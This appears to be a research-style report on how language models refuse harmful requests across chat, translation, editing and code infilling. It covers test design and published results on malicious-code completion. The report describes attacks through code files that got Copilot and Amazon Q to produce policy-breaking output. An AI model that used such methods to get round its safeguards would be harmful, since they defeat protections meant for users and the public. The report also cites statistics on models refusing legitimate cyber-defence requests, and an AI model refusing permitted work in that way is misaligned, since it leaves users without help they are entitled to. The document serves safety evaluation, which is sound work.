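The fake bank e-mail shows that the kind of edit is an unreliable guide to risk. People recognise fraud partly by its spelling mistakes, so even a plain proofread makes the e-mail more dangerous. Summarising can also give the user new abilities if it gathers useful steps scattered through a long manual and puts them in order.

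The model should consider what the text has to do to cause harm, and whether the edit would make it better at that. For example, a dangerous recipe has to be correct, a threat has to frighten, and a fraudulent email has to look genuine.

The model also has to allow for the mix of people who might send the same request. Let q be the share who mean harm, d the extra harm the edit makes possible in each such case, and b the cost of a refusal to each of the others. Helping does more good than harm when

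q × d < (1 − q) × b

Suppose 5% of users mean harm and refusing does 1 unit of harm to each of the others. If correcting commas adds 0.1 units of harm, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.95, so the model should help. If repairing the recipe adds 1,000 units, the left side is 50 and the model should decline, even though 95% of users are harmless. The dispute over supplied text is largely about the size of d, the added harm. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even a clearer translation might add enough harm to justify refusing.

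### What developers have published

OpenAI's policy is close to the one these cases suggest. The October 2025 Model Spec lets a model translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or improve the grammar of text that the user supplies directly. The model may do this even when the output would ordinarily count as restricted content (such as dangerous instructions and private personal data) or sensitive content (such as erotica and gore). In one example, a user asks for an alumni directory to be turned into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should comply.

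Under the exception, the model may use only material from the user's own text. It may not add disallowed content, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit activity. It may not fetch disallowed text from a link or title that the user gives. A good cause such as research does not entitle the user to new disallowed material. The exception never covers sexual content involving minors. It also applies only to information, so an agent may not take a prohibited action even if someone calls it a translation.

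Under a further limit, which is in effect a rule on infilling, the model should not "create or infer missing parts" of the user's disallowed content. If a user supplies the beginning and end of dangerous instructions, the model should decline to fill the gap, just as it should if the user asked for the middle outright. The limit does not cover how a model completing text at a cursor should decline.

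Two kinds of request remain hard to classify. OpenAI permits correcting grammar, but in a badly written harmful recipe this may also clarify the instructions, which it forbids. The fake bank e-mail is hard to classify because OpenAI bars improving a user's plans for illicit activity, which seems to rule out polishing the draft, but also says that the Model Spec does not specifically address some misuse prohibited by its usage policies, such as spamming and scamming. OpenAI says it handles these violations mainly at the system level. A developer who builds an editing tool on a model alone would need to supply that protection.

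The exception dates back at least to the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which allowed transformations of restricted content but not of prohibited content, as the commentator Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as its new basis: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

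The transformation rule seems to have survived in the same form, but this has not been confirmed. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports from the changelog that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, which are separate from the transformation rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the same red lines. Developers who rely on the exception should still check the current wording.

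The new values could support either side of the dispute. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms, which resembles the translator argument. Faithfulness to human intent favours the moderator who needs an exact translation. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and so giving little guidance in difficult cases, and a half-harmful draft is a difficult case. The Model Spec also describes aims more than present behaviour. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

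Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that follows Anthropic's approach would decide whether to translate a hateful leaflet by weighing the purpose and likely effect of the translation, whereas OpenAI's October 2025 rule lists permitted tasks. Such judgement should work better than a list in a case like proofreading a fraudulent e-mail, but it is harder to test because fewer cases have a stated right answer.

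### Judging the output instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The paper illustrates a problem with refusal training using two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious one.

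Safe-completion training rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within a written safety policy. It has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about the policy and then give one of three responses: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, two scoring models rate each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is

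r = h × s

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A response can score well on helpfulness by doing the task or, when that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering useful alternatives.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit activity at the same time. The test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, a threshold that Yuan and colleagues call meaningful facilitation. Troubleshooting is one kind of help the policy covers. If a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

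Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, although its additional failures were probably less severe. The test prompts came from ChatGPT, so the results show little about filling gaps in files.

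The idea of meaningful facilitation suits editing well because it separates edits that make harm easier, such as correcting the quantity in a poison recipe, from edits that don't, such as moving its commas. But the scoring models would have to judge the change. If a model faithfully translates a hateful leaflet for a moderator, a scorer that considers only the output would penalise the translation because it is still hateful. The scorers in OpenAI's method receive both the prompt and the response, so they could compare the two texts if the policy required it.

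Helpfulness scoring suits gap-filling less well than chat, because a chat refusal can earn a good score through its explanation and alternatives, and an empty completion has neither. The invented scores below illustrate what could result.

| Response to a harmful request or gap | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful text in full | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A toned-down text that still breaks the policy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
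| In chat: a refusal with a reason and alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| In a gap: an empty completion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

In chat, the refusal gets the highest reward. When the model fills a gap, the toned-down text gets about three times as much reward as the empty completion, so training would push the model towards mild violations. A developer could correct this by giving an empty completion a high helpfulness score when no safe text fits the gap, or by letting the model send a message outside the document. Autocomplete also leaves little time for the policy reasoning the method teaches.

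### Recommended responses

The recommendations below depend on how much the model's text would add to someone's ability to do harm. They apply only when the user has not stated a harmful aim. If the user has stated one, the model should decline even a minor edit that would serve it.

| Mode | Kind of content | Recommended response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in chat | Dangerous instructions, fraud or threats | Refuse, give a brief reason and offer safe help | The model has its own turn in which to explain |
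| Gap at the cursor | Surrounding text is clearly harmful | Return nothing, with a notice outside the document if the tool allows one | A refusal sentence could break a program or go out in a letter |
| Gap at the cursor | Ambiguous, such as a crime novel or a security test | Complete it, without details that would work as real instructions | Harmless uses are common, and users cannot see a silent false refusal |
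| Gap described in chat | Missing part of harmful instructions | Refuse in the chat turn | Filling the gap creates new harmful content |
| Translating, formatting or correcting grammar | Hateful, violent or moderately dangerous text | Do the task faithfully and add nothing | The user already has the text, and moderators and victims need accuracy |
| Translating, formatting or correcting grammar | Instructions for weapons that could kill many people | Decline | Even a small gain in clarity or readership could be disastrous |
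| Correcting or extending | Faulty instructions for causing harm | Decline, and name the part left undone | The edit could make failed instructions work |
| Polishing, including spelling | Fraud, threats or abuse aimed at a person | Decline, and offer an honest or civil version in chat | Better wording makes the text more effective against its target |
| String in a program, written by an agent | A harmful message inside an ordinary program | Write the program with a marked placeholder, and explain in chat | Most of the work is harmless, and the user can see what is missing |
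| Any mode | Sexual content involving minors | Decline, even if the user supplied the text | No benefit to the user could justify producing it |

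## Designing a test that compares modes fairly

If a model refuses 94% of harmful questions in chat but only 60% of harmful requests to fill a gap, it may be less safe at filling gaps, or the gap-filling requests may have concerned milder harms. A matched test rules out the second explanation by giving the same model the same harmful aims in each mode. The tester chooses the aims, writes a prompt for each aim in every mode, checks that the rewriting preserved the aim, and adds harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The tester then runs all the prompts with the same model and settings, judges the outputs, and compares the modes on each aim.

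### Choosing the aims

A difference in refusals between modes is a fault only if the right response is the same in both. A model may be right to translate a hateful leaflet for a moderator but refuse to write one, so the leaflet is a poor test case for comparing translation with direct requests. The fake bank e-mail is better because the model should refuse to write, complete or polish it.

Testers of coding tools can use public collections of malicious requests, but these do not all measure the same thing. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of between 100 and 12,662 prompts and found three recurring gaps: the collections lack human judgements for checking automated ones, their refusal rates are not comparable, and their categories of malicious programs don't match. Most also rely on single written requests for new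 code. The review groups completing, translating and modifying existing code under one heading, so it can't show how well the collections cover infilling.

Young and Moody separate tests of refusal from tests of accidental bugs. A refusal test measures whether a model declines requests for malicious software. A test of accidental bugs measures whether the code it writes for ordinary requests has flaws that an attacker could exploit. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write insecure login pages.

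Models can also respond differently to requests for malicious programs and requests for security knowledge. In their own unpublished study, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for programs, with a difference of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. This difference can easily distort a comparison of modes. If the chat version asks how a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) works and the infilling version requires the keylogger's code, the test compares knowledge with programs as well as chat with infilling. The chat version should ask for the code too.

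*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), by the same researchers, separates requests for programs from requests for knowledge. Young and Moody had five language models label 3,133 prompts from four earlier collections as one or the other, and took the majority label. The bank has 1,554 requests for programs, with 388 requests for knowledge as a comparison set. All five models agreed on 69.3% of the prompts they labelled. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.876 (95% interval 0.862 to 0.888) on the 2,488 prompts where every model gave a valid label.

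*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) later enlarged the labelled set to 6,675 prompts and changed the panel of models. Kappa was lower, at 0.767, but the old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the prompts that both labelled. The paper describes the second panel as wholly new, although Qwen3-Coder-Next was in both. The labels look stable enough for choosing aims. But they cover only the type of request, and no human labels support them, so they don't show that a language model can judge refusals reliably.

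### Writing each aim in every mode

The question and the fill-in version of a request should make its aim equally clear. A question can state the aim outright, but in a fill-in task the model has to infer it from the surrounding text. If the question contains the word "phishing" and the half-written e-mail does not, the model may refuse the question because of that word. Refusals of plain requests for malicious code fell when Chen and colleagues removed such words.

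The text around a gap also must not give away the harmful part. If it already contains the dangerous steps, the model only has to write a linking sentence, and its completion adds little harm.

The length and type of the surrounding text can matter as much as the mode. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked instruction-tuned coding models to rewrite 70 secure Python samples so that an attacker could tamper with their database queries. Although the requested flaw was the same, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B refused 73% of the requests about longer web applications and 5% of those about short snippets. The two sets of samples also used different database libraries, so length may not be the only cause. A tester who used long files for editing and short ones for infilling could mistake an effect of the files for an effect of the mode.

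Testing each aim in only one wording is misleading too. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful aims to five chat models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most statistically significant effects were reductions in harmful answers. However, different aims drew harmful answers in different forms. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the aims got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the aims in their original wording, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms.

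On average, one form exposed 53% of the aims that failed in at least one of the five forms, and three forms exposed 85%. These percentages apply to the five forms Zhou and colleagues chose, three of which relied on the same translation software, so they don't establish that three wordings are enough in general.

The tester should use the same number of wordings in each mode, because adding wordings can raise the share of aims on which the model fails at least once but can never lower it. With one wording in chat and five in gap-filling, a model that was equally safe in both modes could look less safe in gap-filling. The tester should also prepare the wordings in advance, as Zhou and colleagues did. A model that has to rewrite a harmful prompt before answering it may refuse to rewrite it or may soften the request, so the result would combine how readily it rewrites harmful prompts with how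 readily it answers them.

### Checking that the aim survived

Rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, and a safe answer to the softened version may look like evidence of good refusal training. Zhou and colleagues had a language model compare each new wording with the original. The model judged that the aim had survived in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82.4% of the indirect questions. The same model also judged the answers, and they recommend an independent check.

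To check a prompt with a gap, a tester can show it to people who have not seen the original aim and ask what the missing passage would do. If they can't tell, or think of something harmless, the tester should rewrite the prompt or drop that aim from every mode, so that all modes are still tested on the same aims.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

A model that refused everything would show no difference between modes but would be useless in all of them. To detect this, the test should include harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help embezzling an employer's money with a request for help managing it honestly. A harmless counterpart to the fake bank e-mail could be a genuine notice that a new card is in the post, with a similar greeting and closing. The tester then writes it in the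 same modes as the harmful version.

The look-alikes should include alarming words that have innocent uses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such terms.

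*PurpCode* (2025) describes two ready-made sets of harmless coding requests, one of 750 prompts from the CyberSecEval tests and one of 589 called XSCode. A tester would still have to write versions with a gap for the model to fill. XSCode's usual score is the share of requests that a model answers with secure code, so it counts both false refusals and accidental bugs as failures. A comparison of refusals would need to count the two separately.

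Harmless prompts also help interpret changes in how models respond to harmful ones. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts, 6% to 18% were answered in their original form but refused in at least one new form. This effect is about as large as the one on harmful prompts, which suggests that rewording makes models less predictable in general. The comparison is only approximate because the harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones.

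A further check uses requests that any safe model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) includes 15 of these alongside 47 sets of biology prompts, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same task. If a model answers the 15 requests, its low refusal rate on the 47 sets is weak evidence about those tasks.

### Fixing the settings and running the test

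Comparing a company's chat assistant with its autocomplete tool shows how the two products behave but doesn't isolate the effect of the mode, because the products may use different models, hidden instructions and filters. To isolate it, the tester needs direct access to one model and should keep its version, numerical precision and sampling settings the same throughout. *Willing but Unable* may not have kept precision the same. It describes counting refusals from full-precision models but generating outputs with compressed ones, so its refusal and success rates may not come from exactly the same outputs.

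A raw infilling prompt has no separate place for a system prompt, so the basic chat version should run without one. A tight limit on output length could also skew the comparison by hiding more harm in chat, because a chat answer often begins with an introduction, while a gap completion starts with the content immediately. Zhou and colleagues stopped answers at 256 tokens and note that this may have cut some off before the harmful part.

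Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running the original wordings five times on two models at the least random setting. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, yet none of the 370 aims changed from safe to unsafe for either model. Products often use more random settings, where a tester would need to run each prompt several times to estimate how often the model fails.

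Repeated runs do not replace additional aims, because runs of the same aim tend to turn out alike. Ten runs of each of 200 aims therefore provide fewer than 2,000 independent observations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on statistical software for model tests, cites earlier work in which accounting for repeats made standard errors more than three times as large. Treating all runs and wordings of an aim as one cluster accounts for this dependence.

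### Judging refusals and usable harm separately

An output that isn't a refusal may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of requests written in unusual scripts, found 548 on-topic responses to harmful requests among 12,000 outputs. Only 116 contained specific and usable harmful content, so counting every on-topic response as harmful would have overstated the harm nearly fivefold.

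Zhou and colleagues therefore asked their judge, a Claude model, whether each output declined the request and whether it gave useful help towards the harmful aim. On a sample of 185 outputs, the judge's agreement with a human annotator had a kappa of 0.91 for refusals and 0.86 for harmful help. A detector that searched for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of outputs unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

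*Willing but Unable* shows why a test needs both measures. The table gives the share of requests that each Qwen2.5-Coder model refused and the share in which it added the flaw, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Longer applications: refused | Longer applications: flaw added | Short snippets: refused | Short snippets: flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
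| 7 billion parameters | 73.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% | 94.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the longer applications, the two smaller models had fairly similar success rates for opposite reasons. The 3B model never refused but usually failed, often by copying the secure code and adding a comment, or by changing the wrong part. The 7B model usually refused, but it succeeded in about 81% of the cases where it didn't. A tester who counted only successfully introduced flaws would mistake the 3B model's lack of skill for safety, and that protection would disappear as the model improved. The same tester would underestimate the 14B model's skill because of its refusals.

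A harmless task of similar difficulty helps to distinguish refusal from inability. If a model can make an equally complicated harmless change to the same database query, inability is a less likely explanation for its failure to add the flaw. Carleo and colleagues studied one family of models and one type of flaw. They wanted the insecure code to train programs that detect such flaws, so some of the refusals may have been false refusals.

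Scoring for gaps needs an additional category for empty outputs. The scoring rules that Chowdhury and colleagues use for chat do not count an empty answer or a warning alone as a refusal, but returning nothing may be the best available way to decline to fill a gap. Comparing harmful gaps with their harmless look-alikes helps show whether the model is refusing or is just bad at filling gaps. If it leaves 30% of harmful gaps and 28% of harmless gaps empty, it is probably just bad at filling them. If it leaves 30% of harmful gaps but only 2% of harmless gaps empty, most of the empty outputs are probably refusals.

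The judge should read a completion together with the text around it, since a harmless-looking sentence can complete a dangerous set of instructions. But it should score only the harm the model added. Otherwise, harmful text supplied by the tester would make every output look harmful.

None of the thirteen collections in Young and Moody's review reports how well independent raters agreed on its refusal labels. The review's entry for one collection, MalwareBench, describes a comparison with expert labels on 300 responses, where GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, so the review's claim that no collection gives a human baseline for automated judges is too strong. Young and Moody also cite, as a warning, a correlation of only 0.59 between GPT-4's safety ratings and human ones. In their prompt-bank paper, they report that the median human annotator in the same study reached 0.51.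 People disagree about safety too, so a test needs several human raters as well as several models.

Testers should report the raw rate of agreement alongside kappa, because kappa depends on how common each label is. For two judges it is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of outputs on which they agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges agree on 95% of outputs in both modes, and each labels 94% of the chat outputs and 60% of the gap outputs as refusals. Chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89 in chat and 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 in the gap. Kappa is then about 0.56 in chat and 0.90 in the gap, although the judges agree equally often. The prompt bank contains an extreme case. All 473 prompts from RMCBench, one of its sources, received the same majority label, and kappa for them was −0.001.

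### Comparing the modes aim by aim

Suppose a tester presents one model with 200 harmful aims, each once as a chat question and once as a gap in a text for the model to fill. The counts below are invented.

| | Refused in the gap | Not refused in the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 114 | 74 | 188 |
| Not refused in chat | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model refuses 94% of the aims in chat and 60% in the gap. Only the aims with different outcomes contribute to this difference. Let b be the 74 aims refused only in chat, c the 6 refused only in the gap, and n the 200 aims. The difference is

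(b − c) / n = (74 − 6) / 200 = 0.34

or 34 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between random samples of aims, is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(80 − 68² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.038

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, is about 27 to 41 points. The refusal rate is therefore clearly lower in the gap, if the 200 aims are a fair sample of the harms that matter.

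McNemar's test asks whether a difference this large could plausibly be chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives its formula as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 68² / 80 = 57.8

At the usual 5% level, any value above 3.84 is significant. Chandrahas's software switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 aims have different outcomes.

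Pairing makes an estimate more precise when the same aims tend to be hard in both modes. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Here it reduces the variance by only about 4%, because the model refuses nearly everything in chat, so the chat results barely help predict which gaps it will refuse to fill. Pairing is still useful because the tester can read the 74 aims that the model refused only in chat and look for what they have in common.

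The tester then counts usable outputs. Suppose 9 of the 12 chat answers and 48 of the 80 gap completions would help someone do harm. That is 4.5% of all 200 aims in chat and 24% in the gap, a difference of 19.5 points. The gap is still much more dangerous, although a completion is less likely to be usable (60%) than a chat answer that isn't refused (75%). If 5 aims gave usable output in both modes, 43 did so only in the gap and 4 only in chat, which gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 26 points for the difference.

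Detecting smaller differences requires more aims. If a model refused 10% of aims only in chat and 5% only in the gap, a tester would need about 470 aims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. In Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, the median number of aims with different outcomes was only 26. They acknowledge that they could detect only very lopsided splits with so few, so their non-significant results are weak evidence that a wording has no effect.

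Testing many modes also produces false alarms. Four modes give six pairs, so testing five models takes 30 comparisons. At the 5% level, one or two of these would look significant on average even if the mode made no difference. Holm's correction limits false alarms by using stricter significance thresholds when there are more comparisons. The tester has to count every comparison, including those left out of the final report.

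### Separating the format from the training

The paired comparison shows that models refuse less often when filling a gap, but it does not show why. Investigating the cause requires, at a minimum, testing the same aims in both formats on both the base model and its instruction-tuned version.

| Weights | Format | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Chat | Frequent refusals rule out that the model accepts these aims everywhere |
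| Instruction-tuned | Gap | Usable harmful completions rule out that its refusals carry over fully |
| Base | Gap | Usable completions rule out that the task is too hard for the base model |
| Base | Chat | Rare refusals rule out that the chat format alone produces them |

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used a similar design to study how well models predict human decisions. It tested base and aligned models both on plain text and inside the aligned model's chat template. The study did not examine refusals, but it shows that testing each model in both formats is practical when both sets of weights are available.

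To continue the invented example, suppose the base model refuses 10% of the aims in chat and 2% in the gap, while the instruction-tuned version refuses 94% and 60%. Further training raised refusals by 84 points in chat but only 58 in the gap, so 26 points of its effect are missing there. The other 8 points of the tuned model's 34-point difference between modes also appear in the base model and don't depend on refusal training. If the base model instead appeared to refuse 58% of the gaps, the tuned model's 60% would be no evidence that refusal training carries over. The tester should then check whether the judge had mistaken failed completions for refusals.

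The base model also needs a chat test, because base models can imitate refusals from their training text. In a check reported in the discussion of the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too*, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a simple layout with user and assistant labels. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though some of the refusals were incompetent. Wang and colleagues found that an apologetic opening made a base model refuse safe requests too, which can include questions such as how to stop a Python process. The tester should therefore also give the base model the harmless look-alikes and report the exact layout.

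Testing the base weights can also give a misleading picture of the tuned model's ability. Chang and colleagues found that instruction tuning sometimes damages infilling, so the tuned model may be unable to fill a gap that the base model fills well. Testing the tuned model on harmless gaps would show whether it has this problem.

If a test compares a question in chat with a gap marked by infilling markers, both the task and the markers change, so either could cause a drop in refusals. A third format, in which the user describes the gap in chat, helps separate the two. If the markers or the missing chat template caused the drop, refusals should return in this format.

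Results from one model family may not apply to others. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested three families of instruction-tuned models with parts of the chat template removed from the prompts. Removing the role markers, or the whole template, affected the models differently.

A comparison of released weights also measures the effects of all the training after the base model, not just refusal training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that developers rarely disclose this training in enough detail to explain differences in refusals. In its tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so testers cannot assume that an instruction-tuned model has effective refusal training. A developer can isolate the effect of refusal training by training two versions of a model that differ only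 in whether they include the refusal examples, then running both through the same matched test.

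## What tests of code completion and file editing have found

In tests from 2024 and 2025, models complied with requests for malicious programs far more often when the request included part of the program than when it only described the program. In 2026, four newer models in Copilot's coding agent refused almost every harmful request made in a single step, whether as a chat message or as a file edit. The tests used different models, products and prompts, so the difference in results only partly reflects progress.

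### Requests in words and requests with code

For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) used malicious code from GitHub to write 473 prompts asking for programs such as worms, spyware and ransomware. Of these, 282 described the program in words. The other 191 supplied malicious code. In 100 of them the model had to fill in a missing part, and in 91 it had to translate a complete program into another programming language.

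On average, eleven instruction-tuned models refused 40.36% of the prompts written in words and 11.52% of the prompts with code. The comparison is imperfect because 100 of the prompts written in words also contained a jailbreak template, a stock text meant to get a model to ignore its rules. Without those 100, the average refusal rate for prompts written in words is about 43%.

The table shows refusal rates for five of the models and the average for all eleven. It leaves out the jailbreak templates and divides the descriptions by whether they contained danger words such as "virus" or "attack".

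| Model | Description with danger words | Description without danger words | Gap in malicious code | Translation of malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 88.8% | 69.6% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 35.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 81.3% | 44.1% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 78.8% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of all eleven | 60.8% | 28.4% | 15.4% | 7.3% |

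Much of the drop comes from removing danger words, which more than halved refusals while the request was still a description. Moving from those descriptions to gaps in code lowered the average further, but Llama-3-8B, Mpt-7B and Vicuna-7B refused gaps more often than descriptions without danger words. One possible reason is that the code around each gap made the malicious purpose clearer than a neutrally worded description did. Chen and colleagues had made sure that the code still showed this purpose.

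The gaps were placeholders in an ordinary chat prompt, and each open model received the prompt in its own chat template. The models therefore had a turn in which to refuse, but they rarely did. The lack of a template or a place to refuse cannot explain their low refusal rates. It remains plausible that the models judged the task instead of the content. The test did not directly measure refusals of prompts with infilling markers, which could be even rarer.

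A low refusal rate is also more serious in some columns than in others. In the completion task, the missing parts averaged 3.8 lines of code and never exceeded 17, so the user often had nearly all of the program already. The scoring counted any completion as harmful because it finished a malicious program, even if the added lines were harmless on their own. In translation, the user had the whole program. Translating it can still let it run in new places, but OpenAI's exception for supplied text shows that not all developers regard such help as a failure.

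GPT-4 labelled the answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 269 and found that GPT-4 had recognised all 60 refusals but had also labelled five other answers as refusals. It was much less accurate with meaningless output. Of the 38 answers that the researchers considered unclear, GPT-4 labelled 27 as harmful. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the rates of harmful output.

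### Commercial autocomplete tools

Testing a chat model with a placeholder does not show what happens in an editor, where the product determines the model and the prompt and may filter the output. In *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the inline suggestions of GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. They had GPT-4 write 80 harmful requests based on OpenAI's usage policy, 20 each on illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. They attacked the tools through code files in several ways, ran each attack five times, and had GPT-4 judge whether the output broke the policy.

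The most effective attack succeeded in 99.4% of attempts on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. Against OpenAI's chat models, the same attack succeeded in 68.3% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 23.8% on GPT-4 and 36.5% on GPT-4o.

These figures do not isolate the effect of autocomplete. Copilot then ran on a fine-tuned version of Codex, an older OpenAI coding model, so it differed from GPT-4 in much more than the form of the request. Cheng and colleagues also compare Copilot's 99.4% with the success rates of a well-known chat attack, which were 18.8% on GPT-4 and 0% on GPT-4o. This comparison is weaker evidence because the attacks differ as well as the products.

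A further experiment shows that the completion format alone did not cause the failure. When Cheng and colleagues removed one added element from the attack, its success rate fell to 7.5% on Copilot and 5.0% on Amazon Q, although the tools were still completing code. Without the element, the tools typically wrote ordinary code rather than refusing. Cheng and colleagues think the element made the tools behave like a chat model answering a question. If they are right, Copilot could still answer harmful questions but did not refuse them effectively.

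Amazon Q often cut completions short when the request was sexual, and the attack succeeded notably less often in that category. But when the researchers switched from Python to Go, the attack's overall success rate on Amazon Q rose from 46.3% to 71.3%, while the rate on Copilot barely changed. Because Amazon Q's safeguard depends on the programming language, it probably reacts more to familiar patterns than to the harm itself.

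The study did not include harmless look-alikes or plain chat versions of the 80 requests. It shows that two products could produce harmful text under attack, but not how often they would complete a harmful document that someone had simply begun to write.

### Missing functions and missing blocks

If surrounding code makes refusal less likely, the amount of code missing may matter too. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the RMCBench prompts that had no jailbreak template: 182 descriptions, 36 programs missing a whole function and 64 missing only a block of code. The paper is mainly about a method for disguising such requests, but its results for the plain versions are more useful for comparing modes. The table shows the share of plain requests that each model complied with.

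| Model | Program from a description | Missing function | Missing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 69.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 73.1% | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Qwen-plus | 34.1% | 55.6% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 50.0% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 37.4% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Average | 49.4% | 75.4% | 96.2% |

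All seven models complied more often with a missing function than with a description, and most often with a missing block. The two studies' results are similar where they overlap. Over all 100 gaps, CodeLlama-13B complied with 88% in this study and 91% in the original test, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B complied with 87% and 86%.

The order fits the idea that a fixed context makes a model more likely to continue. When only a block is missing, the model has fewer lines to write and more existing code to match. However, the user also already has more of the malicious program, so a model that takes into account how much it is adding might reasonably help more often. Context also doesn't always lower refusals. Carleo and colleagues found that one model refused far more often when the surrounding code was a long application.

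The descriptions, functions and blocks did not all have the same aims, so this is not a matched test. GPT-4 refused none of the 64 block prompts, but with so few prompts, its true refusal rate on similar ones could be as high as about 5%.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the code did what the request described. On average, 42.6% of answers to the descriptions passed, compared with 64.3% for missing functions and 74.8% for missing blocks. The difference between modes therefore remains when empty or irrelevant answers no longer count. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness. On a sample of 91 answers, though, its judgements matched the researchers' in 94.5% of cases, and GPT-4's matched about as often.

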